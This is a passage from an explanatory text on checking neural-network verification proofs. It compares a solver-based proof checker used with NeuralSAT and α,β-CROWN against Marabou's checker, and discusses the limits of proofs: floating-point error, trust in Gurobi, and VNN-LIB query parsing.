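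In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer use proofs that list only which neurons are active or inactive at each leaf, without the multipliers, so the proof for the small network takes three short lines. The checker rebuilds the optimisation problem for each leaf and solves it again with Gurobi. The format therefore doesn't depend on the verifier, and the researchers adapted both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce it. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each of those verifiers.

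The new checker was tested on 400 true properties of 16 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363 problems, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. Part of that difference comes from the verifiers, since NeuralSAT is much faster than Marabou on these networks. On 54 problems that Marabou had verified, the slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's.

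The proofs from α,β-CROWN had 230 leaves on average, and those from NeuralSAT had 95. The largest proof trees had more than 10,000 leaves. NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check because they had more unstable neurons, about 600 on average compared with about 410 for α,β-CROWN. Across the configurations tested, the checker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the proofs it received.

However, this checker assumes Gurobi is correct. Gurobi is a large commercial program that computes in floating point, so the checker can still accept a false proof when a leaf's margin is very close to zero. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers as a precaution. A certificate with multipliers is larger, but a checker can confirm it without a solver.

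Another approach is to prove once that a verifier's bounding formulas are sound for every network, instead of checking each result separately. According to a talk abstract from SPLASH (2025), a programming languages conference, experts currently write such proofs by hand, which slows the development of new methods. Such a proof would not by itself rule out rounding errors or bugs in the code that implements the formulas.

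The competition does not yet require proofs for "unsat" answers. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

### What a checked proof covers

A checked proof applies to one network, one input set and one threshold. Retraining the network or rounding its weights to 8 bits produces a different network, which needs a new proof. A proof that the margin stays above zero does not show that it stays above 0.1.

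The proof also usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. To apply it to a running program, we need a number E such that the program's margin never differs from the exact margin by more than E anywhere in the box. A lower bound above E then proves that the program's margin is positive throughout the box. If E is 0.001, a bound of 0.2 is large enough, but a bound of 0.0005 is not. A new library or processor may change E, even if the weights stay the same.

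Finally, the checker has to read the property correctly. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. A verifier that misreads a query can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. VNN-LIB 2.0 reduces this risk with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, but a parser cannot detect that the person who wrote the query chose the wrong box or reversed an inequality.
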